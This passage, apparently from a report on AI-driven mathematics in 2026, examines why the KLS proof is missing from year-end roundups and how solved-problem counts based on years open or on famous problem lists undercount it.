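If the KLS proof had appeared in a quieter month, it would probably have caused rather more argument about credit. It would probably still have drawn few complaints about readability, because the geometers' version addressed that problem.

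### Roundups and counts of solved problems

Roundups of the year's AI mathematics mostly leave out KLS. VentureBeat's, from 27 November, covers ten days of that month, so KLS wouldn't be expected among its main stories. But its recap of earlier developments that year also leaves out KLS, while highlighting Navier–Stokes and Erdős's problems.

*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) compares problems by how long they had been open. It counts a total of 26,000 years for problems that people and machines had answered, or claimed to have answered, in 19 months. KLS was open for 31 years, so it would make up about 0.1% of that total. This measure gives more weight to older problems, whether or not anyone had worked on them seriously.

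Counts based on lists have a different bias. In August, before the KLS proof, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considered counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium problems, and called this a crude metric. KLS is on none of those three lists, so its proof would not have changed the count. Leech and colleagues credit OpenAI's October release with solving 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI models produced that ranking, and KLS was not in the release.

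In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, djbinder (2026) wrote that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. The KLS proof fits that description, but the post's opening mentions the Riemann hypothesis and not KLS.
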